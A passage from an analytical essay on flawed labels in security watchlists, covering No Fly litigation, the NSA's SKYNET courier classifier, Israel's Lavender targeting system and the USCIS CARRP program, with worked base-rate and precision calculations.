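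By the trial that December, the government had conceded that she was not a threat. Judge William Alsup ruled in January 2014 that the government had denied her due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. He ordered officials to correct the mistake in every watchlist and database it had reached, and to certify that they had done so. Removing her name from only the No Fly list would have left copies of the error elsewhere.

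In 2009, the government put Ibrahim back on the wider watchlist, this time under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard. It never publicly explained why, even after she won her case, so the public still cannot assess that entry.

*Latif v. Holder* challenged the redress system as a whole. Ten people sued in 2010 after airlines stopped them from flying. TRIP would not then tell them whether they were on the No Fly list, or why. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2011, ruling that only appeals courts could review TSA's orders. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it the next year because the Screening Center, not TSA, decided who was on the list.

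In June 2014, Judge Anna Brown ruled that the old procedures for contesting a label violated due process. She did not decide whether any particular label was correct. The government responded with the 2015 system that Khalid later used. It also told several plaintiffs that they were not on the list, and the court dismissed their claims.

By the time the case returned to the Ninth Circuit as *Kashem v. Barr*, four plaintiffs remained, all US citizens. The government alleged that one had received weapons training and fought in Somalia, that another had also trained there, and that a third had promoted the lectures of Anwar al-Aulaqi, a cleric whom a US drone strike later killed. The fourth was the man who had traveled to Yemen. The court stressed that nobody had proven these allegations. None of the men had been charged with a crime, and all disputed the government's conclusions.

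All four had replied to their letters, but none had sent supporting evidence. The court upheld the new procedures as they applied to these men, or found that any shortcomings had not changed the result. It also rejected the complaint that the No Fly criteria were too vague. The judges agreed it was "a valid concern" that the criteria did not specify which associations, travel or online activity would raise suspicion, but decided that these plaintiffs had fair notice. In the Yemen case, they relied on the classified filing.

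*Kashem* therefore shows that judges who read the secret evidence did not think these four listings were arbitrary. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the list, because these were the entries the government chose to keep defending after telling other plaintiffs they were free to fly.

### The wider watchlist and the recruitment of informants

Most people on the watchlist can fly, and courts have given them less protection than people barred from flying. About two dozen Muslims sued in 2016 in *Elhady v. Kable*. Israel Hayom's *Appeals court upholds constitutionality of terror watchlist* (2021) reports that they blamed their listings for trouble with travel and other parts of life, and had no meaningful way to clear their names.

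A trial judge ruled for the plaintiffs in 2019, but the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, overturned that decision in March 2021. It held that delays at airports and borders did not take away enough liberty to require better procedures. It also found no public damage to the plaintiffs' reputations, partly because the government does not publish the list. The secrecy that kept them from answering the accusations against them therefore also weakened their claim of public disgrace. The court did not need to decide whether they belonged on the list, because the case depended on how much harm a listing causes.

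In *Tanvir v. Tanzin*, Muslim men alleged that FBI agents had used the No Fly list to pressure them into becoming informants. An appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of their claims for damages, as Dawn's *Muslim men on No Fly List lose appeal* reports, but Judge Gerard Lynch criticised the agents for "falsely and in bad faith accusing them of terrorism". Because the case ended before trial, the judges had to assume the men's account was true. If it was, a classifier trained on the list would be learning partly from whom the FBI wanted as informants.

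### When the government removes people who sue

A lawsuit can prompt the government to look at an entry again. GAO describes an informal policy for people who have both sued and filed a watchlist-related complaint with TRIP. The Center's redress office asks the relevant agencies to review the underlying information and gives them ten days to send any updates that might affect the person's status. If the person no longer meets the criteria, the Center may remove the entry before a judge examines it.

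This is good for the person concerned, but it changes which entries courts examine. If agencies withdraw weak entries and defend strong ones, judges will mostly see the strong ones. A run of government victories would then be weak evidence about the typical entry. This is another case of selective labels, because courts rule only on entries that the government was willing to defend.

Removing someone from a watchlist used to end many court cases. In July 2019, for example, officials told a man named Kovac that he was off the No Fly list, and a Texas court then dismissed his No Fly claims as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. The Fifth Circuit (2024) recounts this in a later appeal.

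In *FBI v. Fikre* (March 2024), the Supreme Court limited the government's ability to end a watchlist lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, had sued in 2013. According to Jenner & Block, the law firm that represented him, his listing had stranded him overseas for four years. While the case was pending, the FBI removed him without explanation and promised not to list him again "based on the currently available information". The justices ruled unanimously that this did not make the case moot, because the government could still list Fikre again if he repeated whatever had put him on the list.

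*Fikre* allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not require the government to explain why it had removed the plaintiff from the list. Officials may have discovered an error, decided that he had changed, or wanted to avoid a ruling. Anyone studying the database afterwards would see only that the label was gone.

The decision has already helped another plaintiff, Saadiq Long. The government took him off the No Fly list during his lawsuit, and an earlier panel ordered the dismissal of his No Fly claims. In August 2025, the Fourth Circuit (2025) revived them as far as the law on TSA orders allows. Long is still on the wider watchlist. He could challenge that entry too because the government had denied him credentials for trucking work (Fourth Circuit, 2025), a more concrete loss than the delays in *Elhady*.

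### Khalid's two cases

Khalid challenged both of his labels in court. The D.C. Circuit ruled against him in both cases on April 14, 2026, about seven years after the airline had turned him away.

In the No Fly case, the D.C. Circuit asked whether "substantial evidence" supported TSA's decision, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as proof. It called its review of such decisions highly deferential. Khalid suspected that the government had relied on unreliable statements by his estranged mother. The judges read the secret record and found TSA's decision reasonable, but they kept the record sealed, so he still does not know whether he was right. He had also argued that the listing standards allow officials to consider race and religion. The judges wrote that the secret record confirmed that TSA had relied on permissible factors in his case.

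The judges noted that the Administrator's findings "closely tracked" the Center's recommendation. They thought this natural, since the Center oversees the intelligence and knows more about it. But an auditor should hesitate to count the Administrator's agreement as independent confirmation of the label, because a false report in the Center's file could mislead both agencies.

The other case concerned the wider watchlist. In the D.C. Circuit's *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* (2026), the majority accepted that the listing could cause Khalid real harm, including searches at land borders and delays to his wife's visa, but held that the trial court could do nothing about the entry. Everyone on the No Fly list must also be on the watchlist, so taking Khalid off the watchlist would automatically take him off the No Fly list. That would undo an order by TSA's Administrator, which only an appeals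 court can do.

The appeals court can review TSA's order, but in such a case it cannot order the Center, which controls the watchlist, to do anything. Khalid would apparently have to get off the No Fly list before he could ask a court to remove his underlying watchlist entry. People on the Selectee list, a less serious label, do not face this obstacle and so have a better chance of contesting their underlying entries.

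Judge Cornelia Pillard, who wrote the opinion against Khalid in the No Fly case, dissented in the watchlist case. Papers, Please!, a civil-liberties group, argues in its post *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (2026) that the two rulings together deny him "any meaningful review". This is a fair description of the watchlist ruling, in which the court never considered the evidence. It is less fair to the No Fly ruling, because three judges read the file, although they had no power to test the Center's work directly.

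The D.C. Circuit also notes that the Center keeps reviewing No Fly entries after TSA's final order and can remove someone at any time. The court cites its decision in *Fahmi Moharam v. TSA* (2025) for the point that such a removal would override the Administrator's decision. The agency that made the label can therefore always withdraw it, even when the person labelled has no way left to challenge it.

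### Did anyone validate the predictions?

A No Fly entry is partly a prediction, because it asserts that a person poses a threat. Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer who was an expert for the plaintiffs in the *Latif* litigation, argued that the government had never validated its predictions. Nobody had shown that people who met the criteria went on to commit terrorism more often than similar people who did not meet them.

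He used a base-rate example to explain why this matters. Suppose that 100 people in a population of one million are terrorists, and that a method of finding them has a specificity of 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 others, or 9,999 people. Even if it also catches all 100 terrorists, they make up only about 1% of the 10,099 people it flags.

The government replied that analysts assess intelligence about particular individuals rather than screen the population with a statistical test, and that courts should defer to the analysts' judgement. The Ninth Circuit described similar safeguards, under which agencies need "articulable intelligence" and not just a hunch.

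On whether future crimes can be predicted, the court relied on older Supreme Court cases about detaining juveniles before trial and sentencing murderers in Texas, one of which had found "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct". The plaintiffs objected that the people in those cases had lawyers and hearings and could see the evidence, and that a judge had found probable cause against them or a jury had convicted them. They added that courts had decades of experience with such predictions, while the government had identified no reliable signs that someone would commit terrorism.

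In the vagueness ruling, the judges said that these points had more to do with the plaintiffs' due-process claims, and did not reject the points on their merits. The court then upheld the procedures. It also held that the claim that the listings themselves violated due process had to be brought in an appeals court rather than a trial court. Khalid later brought such a claim in the D.C. Circuit, which rejected it because Americans have no fundamental right to travel by plane. The court therefore did not have to consider whether the predictions were any good.

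The government is right that Sageman's example does not describe how the list works. If officials wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the list would contain about 3.4 million of them, but it contains fewer than 6,000 US persons. Even if all of them were innocent, the specificity across the whole population would be above 99.998%.

But that figure is high mainly because officials never consider listing most people, so it does not show that the entries are sound. It is more useful to look at the people they do consider. The results there depend on how many of those people are terrorists and how often officials wrongly list the others, and both numbers are unknown. This table shows the precision for several possibilities, assuming that officials list every terrorist they consider.

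| Terrorists among the people considered | Precision at 99% specificity | Precision at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 34% |

Evidence about individuals can greatly increase the share of listed people who are terrorists. If a good tip leads officials to a group in which 1 in 20 people is a terrorist, a specificity of 99% means that most of the people they list are terrorists. If they follow up thousands of poor tips, most of the people they list may still be innocent. The base-rate argument still holds in this form, although the 1% in Sageman's example does not.

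Officials must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an informant's report leads the FBI to investigate a man, and an analyst then lists him because of that report. The report may justify placing him in the 1-in-20 group, but the analyst needs new evidence to separate him from the other 19.

The standard for listing someone is reasonable suspicion, which is lower than "more likely than not." More than half of the people listed could therefore be innocent even if officials applied the standard correctly every time.

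## Intelligence classifiers trained on suspected militants: SKYNET and Lavender

Intelligence agencies have trained classifiers on people they already suspected, then judged the results against other suspicions. Two of these systems are known in some detail. SKYNET was a US program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Lavender, according to Israeli intelligence officers, scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. The high accuracy figures reported for both systems depended on labels that nobody outside the agencies could check.

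### The SKYNET experiment

In 2012, the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a handful of phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find more. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked, shows how the agency's researchers searched for them.

The researchers started with metadata from about 55 million phone identities that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. Metadata records when and where someone used a phone and whom they called, but not what they said. The researchers used these records to calculate 80 features for each phone, such as how many cell towers it had connected to and how many calls it received per day. They did not trace calls to or from known suspects, so a phone could score high because of its owner's habits alone.

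For courier labels, they had seven phone identities, each a phone number paired with the code on a SIM card. For non-courier labels, they drew 100,000 Pakistani numbers at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. This was fairly safe, because even if couriers used 1,000 of the 55 million phones, a random 100,000 would include only about two of them.

To test a method, the researchers hid one of the seven courier phones, trained the classifier on the other six and on random phone numbers, and then scored the hidden phone. They repeated this for each courier phone. A method works well if the hidden phones score higher than almost all the random numbers.

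The first method averaged the profiles of the known couriers and measured how close each phone came to that average. It did badly, flagging 20% of the random phones to catch half of the couriers, or 43% when it used only data on outgoing activity. Tossing a coin for each phone would flag about half of both groups.

The researchers then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether a phone connected to more than ten towers. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, and a phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's. With the same seven courier phones, the forest could catch half of the couriers while flagging only 0.18% of the random phones.

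This rate fell to 0.008% when the researchers added more training labels. They searched a database of intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected phone numbers from the matching reports, and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

| Method and courier labels | Random phones flagged when half of couriers are missed | Phones in the top 500 that the NSA already targeted | The same in the top 100 |
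|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 0.64 (expected) | 0.13 (expected) |
| Random forest, seven courier phones | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, seven courier phones plus numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

### What seven phones can show

A false-alarm rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones means about 99,000 false alarms. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* both reported that figure. The later rate of 0.008% means about 4,400 false alarms. If Pakistan had 100 courier phones, even the better random forest would flag only 50 of them along with those 4,400 others, a precision of about 1%.

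These totals assume that the NSA would treat every phone above the cut-off as suspicious. Analysts could instead start at the top of the ranking and stop after a few hundred.

The small number of couriers is harder to get around. The researchers set the cut-off so that about half of the hidden courier phones scored above it. With seven phones, the cut-off falls near the fourth-highest score, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on how that one phone happened to score. Seven other couriers could have led to a quite different cut-off.

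The miss rate is just as uncertain. If a classifier finds four couriers out of seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share it would find in general runs from about 18% to 90%. This range assumes that the seven are typical couriers, but they were the ones the NSA had already discovered. They may also have been fewer than seven people. If one courier used two SIM cards, the random forest could have been trained on one and credited with finding the other.

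Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the program "bad science". He warned that testing a model on its own training records makes the results "ridiculously optimistic", as Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* reports. The slides show that the researchers held out the courier phones one at a time, which avoids this problem, but not whether they used separate sets of randomly chosen phone numbers for training and for counting false alarms. If they used the same set, the forest had already been trained to classify those phones as innocent, and its real false-alarm rate would be higher.

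The labels from intelligence reports have other weaknesses. A report that contains the word "courier" might give the number of a courier's cousin, or of a man an analyst had ruled out. The researchers also kept only phones with interesting travel patterns, so they chose the labels partly by the behaviour the classifier was supposed to discover. The extra labels improved some results, but the second forest did slightly worse than the first on a measure that rewards ranking a hidden courier near the top.

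### Suspects as confirmation

The researchers also ran the forests on all 55 million phones. They had no list of the true couriers among the phones' users, so they counted how many of the top-ranked phones were "tasked", meaning the NSA had already targeted them for surveillance. The second forest put 21 tasked phones in its top 500, and the researchers took this to mean they were "on the right track".

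This result is better than chance, but it compares one set of suspicions with another. The researchers expected 0.64 tasked phones in 500 by chance, or about one in 780. If that rate held across all 55 million phones, the NSA was already targeting roughly 70,000 of them, far more than there were al-Qaeda couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list of tasked phones included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

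Some of the 21 may also have been training examples. A number that appears in an intelligence report about couriers is the sort the NSA would already be targeting. If the researchers left the training numbers among the 55 million, the forest would have ranked those phones near the top because it was trained on them, and they would have counted as successes. This could explain part of the rise from 5 tasked phones to 21, although the slides don't show whether the researchers removed the training numbers.

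The other 479 phones in the top 500 were not tasked. According to another slide, the researchers had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" (a *selector* is the NSA's word for a phone number or similar identifier). Since a tasked phone near the top counted as confirmation and an untasked one could count as a discovery, hardly any result would, on this reading, have counted against the classifier.

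### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide maps the travels of the highest-scoring phone that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore. The NSA thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide shows his photo and his number in TIDE, the classified database behind the watchlist, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera.

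The Intercept pointed out that Zaidan must have been under suspicion before SKYNET flagged him, since he already had a number. The researchers used him to show the program's power, so his earlier designation seemed to confirm his SKYNET score. The slides contain no evidence for the designation, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it.

Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received bin Laden's taped messages for broadcast. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, said that by such a standard "any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be suspect".

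Zaidan's reporting could have produced both labels. An analyst could have listed him because he met al-Qaeda leaders, and the classifier could have flagged him because he travelled where couriers travel. The two labels would then have the same cause, so their agreement would add no evidence that he was a member.

Files from bin Laden's compound are consistent with Zaidan's account of himself. In 2010, bin Laden sent suggestions for a documentary Zaidan was making, but he also worried that somebody might plant a tracking chip on journalists who came to meetings.

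The Brotherhood label is less clear. In August 2025, Zaidan became media adviser to Syria's president. Jordan Daily reported that analysts saw the appointment as a possible sign of rapprochement with the Brotherhood, "or at least with one of its former figures". If he once belonged to the Brotherhood, that label was right or out of date, but the other label on the slide could still be false.

Zaidan sued in 2017, claiming that SKYNET had led the government to put him on a list of people it might kill. A trial judge dismissed his claims because he could not plausibly connect SKYNET to such a list, and he did not appeal. The D.C. Circuit then ended his co-plaintiff's case in *Kareem v. Haspel* (Henderson, 2021). The co-plaintiff, a journalist who said he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes in Syria, had not plausibly shown that the United States carried out those strikes or aimed them at him.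 No judge ruled on whether either man's label was correct.

### How the NSA may have used the results

A second NSA presentation, which The Intercept also published, lists the courier models among several tools, including searches for frequent SIM swapping and overnight trips. It calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports. It is unknown how often analysts rejected a high-scoring phone or whether the NSA kept using the 2012 models.

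Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His statement shows that metadata played a part in strikes, but not that SKYNET's scores did. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that the government probably used tools like SKYNET as one source of intelligence among several, rather than choosing targets with SKYNET alone. It adds that Martin Robbins, in The Guardian, also questioned whether the scores were a basis for targeting at all.

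The defenders have a fair point, since a poor classifier can still produce useful leads if someone investigates each one properly, using evidence that did not go into the score.

### Precision measured against a faulty list

An agency can easily calculate what share of the people a classifier flags are on the agency's own list. To work out the classifier's true precision, an overseer also has to know how often the list's labels are right.

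Let *a* be the share of flagged people who match the list. Let *q1* be the share of those matches who truly have the property, and *q0* the share of the other flagged people who truly have it. Adding the two groups together gives

true precision = a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0

A hypothetical classifier flags 1,000 people, 900 of whom are on the list, so the agency reports a precision of 90%. If 65% of those 900 and 1% of the other 100 are really militants, the classifier has flagged 586 militants (585 + 1), and its true precision is 58.6%.

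| q1 | True precision when a = 0.90 and q0 = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.856 |
| 0.65 | 0.586 |
| 0.35 | 0.316 |

The agency would report 90% in all three cases.

An overseer cannot use the accuracy of the whole list as *q1*, because the classifier flags only some of the entries. The value of *q1* will be higher than the list's accuracy if the classifier mostly flags entries with strong evidence, and lower if it has learned the mistakes that the list's makers tend to repeat.

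A faulty list can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If half of the people it flags are on the list, and 90% of those and 70% of the rest are militants, its true precision is 80%, but the agency would report 50%.

For SKYNET's top 500, *a* was 21/500, or 0.042, if tasked phones serve as the list. Even if all 21 belonged to real couriers, the true precision would depend almost entirely on the 479 phones that the NSA had not yet tasked. Precision would be about 5% if 1% of those 479 belonged to couriers, and about 52% if half did.

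### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham on a system of that name that the Israeli army had used in the first weeks of the Gaza war. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind the system's choices. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male.

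That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or policeman.

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning, which starts from a few confirmed militants and a large unlabelled population. The program looks for people whose phone use, movements, payments, family ties and other data resemble those of the confirmed cases. It gives each person a score from 1 to 100, and the army can set a threshold above which people become targets.

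A score of 80 on such a scale does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that someone is a militant. To turn resemblance to confirmed militants into a probability, the builders would have to know roughly what share of all militants they had already confirmed, and whether those were typical of the rest. The confirmed cases are the militants Israeli intelligence found, so they are another example of selective labels.

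The confirmed cases may not all have been militants either. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. He worried that training on their communication patterns would make the system more likely to select civilians. Another source said the number of targets depended on how broadly the army defined an operative, and that a broad definition included police and civil defence staff.

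According to Abraham's sources, the error estimate came from intelligence staff manually checking a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff concluded that Lavender had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in about 90% of cases. About two weeks into the war, after this check, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists.

This was a much better sample than SKYNET's seven phones. With 300 people, the margin of error on a 90% result is only about three percentage points. But a larger sample cannot correct a loose definition of affiliation. If the reviewers also counted a civil defence worker as affiliated with Hamas, they would have marked Lavender's classification as correct.

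In the formula, *a* is then 0.90 and *q1* is the share of the "correct" cases who were really militants. Even if *q1* were 1, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes. Each ten-point drop in *q1* would add about 3,300. Nobody has published a figure for *q1*. The number of mistakes also depends on what the label is for. Just Security notes that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target, since whether a civilian has lost protection from attack depends largely on what that person has done.

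The 90% also applies only to the definition and threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. The army was under pressure to find more targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a newspaper account of a cabinet discussion some 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By November 10, 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

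These numbers do not prove that anyone lowered Lavender's threshold, and many of the targets did not come from Lavender. But lowering a threshold is a quick way to get more names, and the people it adds are necessarily those who, of everyone flagged, least resemble the confirmed militants.

The Israeli military disputed the 2024 reports. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that an analyst had to examine each target independently. If analysts did so, they would have caught many of Lavender's errors, but the officers described the opposite. The military's response included no error rate or definition of the label, so it does not help outsiders decide between the two accounts. In the *Civilian harm* interview, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock says that the military itself describes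 Lavender as an advanced system to track down and target militants.

In June 2026, Woodcock and Rehak published a legal and technical analysis concluding that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. In September, Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *Naza*, a documentary in which soldiers describe the army's targeting methods, at the Venice film festival. Both add to the public record, but the analysis relies on earlier journalism for its claims about the data, and the film comes partly from the journalist who broke the story. As far as is publicly known, no independent body has examined the training labels or repeated the manual check. Nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that people in Gaza could learn their scores or challenge them before a strike.

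## Immigration and travel decisions that inherit a security flag

Agencies often act on labels they did not make. In 2008, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for citizenship and green cards, began treating every applicant on the terrorist watchlist as a "national security concern". Officers could also apply this label to other applicants on weaker evidence. USCIS did not tell applicants about the label, and some waited years for a decision.

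USCIS calls this the Controlled Application Review and Resolution Program, or CARRP. Much of what the public knows about it comes from *Wagafe v. Trump*, a class action that immigrants filed in January 2017, later renamed *Wagafe v. Biden* and *Wagafe v. USCIS*. Abdiqafar Wagafe, a Somali refugee, applied for citizenship in November 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), USCIS took no steps to decide his application until February 22, 2017, about a month after the lawsuit was filed. It interviewed him and approved the application that day.

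### How an applicant became a "concern"

USCIS ran background checks on everyone who applied for citizenship. If a check pointed to a watchlist entry and the Terrorist Screening Center (now the Threat Screening Center) confirmed the match, the officer had to treat the applicant as a "known or suspected terrorist" and therefore a national security concern.

In *Expert Report of Marc Sageman*, written for the plaintiffs, Sageman (2023) explains that USCIS also automatically labelled people "Confirmed" concerns if agencies had listed them under exceptions to the reasonable-suspicion standard, without looking for any link to terrorism. Yet a senior official at the Center had declared in another lawsuit that such people "are not considered known or suspected terrorists". Agencies share their details so that visa and immigration officers can screen them more closely, and some are listed only as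 relatives or associates of somebody else on the list.

| Reason for the flag | USCIS's label | Who judged the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist under the ordinary standard | Known or suspected terrorist | Agencies outside USCIS |
| On the watchlist under an exception | Confirmed | Agencies outside USCIS |
| An officer could describe a link to a security threat | Confirmed | USCIS |
| An officer saw a possible sign of a threat but no clear link | Not Confirmed | USCIS |

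For everyone else, officers looked for an "articulable link", meaning a connection to a threat that they could describe in a few simple sentences. The connection could run through any number of other people. Possible signs included an applicant's job, training, travel, technical skills and knowledge of foreign languages, as well as concerns about a relative, roommate, co-worker or friend. The training materials told officers to rely on evidence, not instinct, and from 2020 they stated that religion and national origin were not signs of a concern.

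Officers could also refer people without finding a link. In one training presentation, the answer to whether they could do so based on such signs alone was "YES – we do it all the time." According to 2017 materials that Sageman quotes, it was "better to over-refer and resolve" than to make no referral.

Sageman cites government data showing that, of the cases outside the "known or suspected terrorist" category, 65% were labeled Not Confirmed and 22.3% Confirmed. The rest may be concerns that USCIS had resolved, which had a separate label. The 22.3% is hard to interpret because it combines links that USCIS officers had themselves described with exceptions copied from the watchlist.

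The court reports lower shares of Confirmed cases among citizenship applications in CARRP between fiscal years 2013 and 2019. It found that 3% of the applications USCIS had decided were Confirmed, as were 13% of those still pending. These figures cover a different group of cases from Sageman's, but Confirmed cases are a minority in both.

A first screen can reasonably refer too many people, as mammograms do, if the second test is quick and examines the original suspicion. Under CARRP, the second review was often slow and did not examine the original suspicion.

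### From the flag to the decision

After identifying a concern, officers first checked whether the applicant was eligible. If they found a legal ground for refusal, they could refuse the application without investigating the concern further. Otherwise USCIS contacted the agency that held the information, often the FBI or another part of the Department of Homeland Security.

Local officers were not allowed to pursue the evidence behind the most serious label, a place on the terrorist watchlist. Only headquarters could, and only "as a last resort", when USCIS had found no other ground for refusal. USCIS could therefore refuse a suspected terrorist's application without anyone there having examined the evidence against him.

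If the concern remained, a senior official had to agree before an officer could approve the application. For people on the watchlist, that official was the Director or Deputy Director of USCIS. The officer could instead refuse the application on some other ground. Officers often could not cite the security information because it was classified or belonged to another agency. One presentation therefore taught them to "use parallel construction to build a new path" from the applicant to a refusal, "using only facts that we can disclose".

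Suppose someone falsely reports that an applicant sends money to a militant group. An officer who cannot disclose the tip searches the file and finds a foreign trip that the applicant forgot to declare. The undeclared trip may be a lawful reason to refuse him. He can respond to that reason but not to the tip, even though the officer might not have searched so thoroughly without it.

In August 2020, members of the citizenship class had been waiting an average of 881 days for a decision, with a median of 588. These figures overstate the typical wait because the class excludes anyone whose case took less than six months. But among cases that USCIS had decided, those in CARRP took two and a half times as long as others.

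Some of the delay was deliberate. If USCIS doesn't decide a citizenship application within 120 days of interviewing the applicant, the applicant can ask a court to step in. The guidance strongly encouraged officers to identify all possible grounds for refusal before scheduling the interview, and a training slide warned them to "be careful of starting a clock". As a result, the people with the most to contest had to wait longest before they could go to court this way. After the lawsuit began, USCIS identified a large number of CARRP cases that were ready for a decision and decided 6,000 of them.

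### Reading the approvals and refusals

USCIS eventually approved about 82% of the citizenship applications it processed through CARRP between 2013 and 2019. The approvals show that the flag was a poor guide to eligibility, which is what USCIS had to decide. They don't show that 82% of the flags were wrong, because USCIS could approve someone while the security concern remained. An applicant whose brother plans attacks, for example, can still meet every requirement for citizenship.

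Over the same years, by contrast, USCIS approved 25 people labelled as known or suspected terrorists and refused 193, an approval rate of 11%. Someone evaluating the watchlist might take the 89% refusal rate as evidence that the list identifies unsuitable applicants.

Treating the refusals as independent evidence that the label was right would be circular, because the label helped cause them. Officers knew about the label when they searched for grounds to refuse, and they needed the agency's head or a deputy to sign off on any approval. A 2015 internal email read, "KSTs [known or suspected terrorists] cannot be approved."

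A classifier trained on past applications would have the same problem. If the label were "national security concern" and the inputs included watchlist status, the classifier would match the label for everyone on the watchlist, but only by reproducing USCIS's rule. If the developer removed watchlist status, the classifier would rely on other facts that correlate with a referral, such as nationality. That pattern would be easy to learn, because USCIS referred 1.46% of citizenship applicants from Muslim-majority countries to CARRP and 0.12% of applicants from elsewhere.

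### How a label loses its history

Suppose an agency adds a woman to the watchlist under an exception, because her brother is on it and the agency wants immigration officers to look at her more closely. USCIS records her as a Confirmed concern. An officer then refuses her application over a mistake in her employment history, and a researcher later downloads a dataset that lists her case as "refused".

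The first label meant that she was worth a closer look, while "Confirmed" suggests that somebody had already looked. The first agency did not pass on its reason for the entry or the standard it used, and by the last step even the security flag is missing. Everyone may still have followed the rules, and every record may be accurate.

Suppose the agency learns that it had confused her brother with another man, and removes her and her brother from the list. If her application is still pending, USCIS may notice the change when it checks the list again. If USCIS has already refused her, the decision cites her employment history, so nothing in it would prompt anyone to reopen the case. This is why it mattered that the judge in Rahinah Ibrahim's case ordered officials to correct the FBI's mistake in every database it had reached.

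Agencies may also issue few corrections in the first place. Sageman, who monitored threat reports inside the government for years, saw a great deal of derogatory information and relatively few retractions. He says the FBI rewarded agents for incriminating information but tended not to reward them for clearing someone. This is one man's experience, though the incentive he describes is plausible.

Sageman doubts that agencies check much when one passes a label to another. Between 2008 and 2017, the Screening Center added 1,137,254 people to the watchlist and rejected only 16,987 nominations, about 1.5% of the total. Careful nominations could also explain the low rejection rate, but he points out that the Center's reviewers typically have no direct knowledge of the underlying information, so they cannot tell whether an informant was lying.

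### The government's defence and the lawsuit's outcome

USCIS argued that CARRP changed how it investigated people but not who qualified for citizenship. Congress requires the agency to investigate applicants, and after the September 11 attacks Congress widened the terrorism-related grounds for keeping people out. The government's lawyers called CARRP "simply a different investigative loop" and said that telling applicants about a concern before a decision could interfere with other agencies' investigations.

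Sageman questions whether the program made anyone safer. The applicants already lived in the United States, and withholding citizenship does not stop them from planning an attack. This is a good argument against long delays, since a dangerous applicant stays in the country while he waits. It is weaker against refusals, because citizenship would give that applicant a US passport and protection from deportation.

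In January 2025, Judge Lauren King of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington accepted most of the government's legal arguments. She held that USCIS had authority to investigate as broadly as CARRP directed and that keeping the label secret did not violate due process. The plaintiffs had not shown that USCIS had wrongly refused anyone. King sympathised with their complaint that the government had withheld evidence on that point, but she would not find the program unlawful "based on correlation alone".

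King also rejected the claim of discrimination. The government attributed the higher referral rate for applicants from Muslim-majority countries to higher levels of terrorism there, and noted that USCIS approved these applicants at about the same rate as others in CARRP. In more than 90% of referrals, another agency was the first or only source of the information. King thought this undermined the idea that bias at USCIS caused the referrals.

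This is fair to USCIS, but it exposes a gap in oversight. USCIS can say that it relied on information from another agency, which can reply that it never decided anyone's citizenship. A lawsuit against USCIS may therefore never test the other agency's evidence.

The plaintiffs won on one important point when King found the program "arbitrary and capricious", a legal term for a policy that an agency has not properly reasoned through. USCIS had not explained why it adopted CARRP or what evidence it had considered, and it had ignored its duty to decide applications within a reasonable time. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the plaintiffs, called the ruling a vindication in *Court Rules Cruel Immigration Policy is Unlawful* but acknowledged that the constitutional claims had failed.

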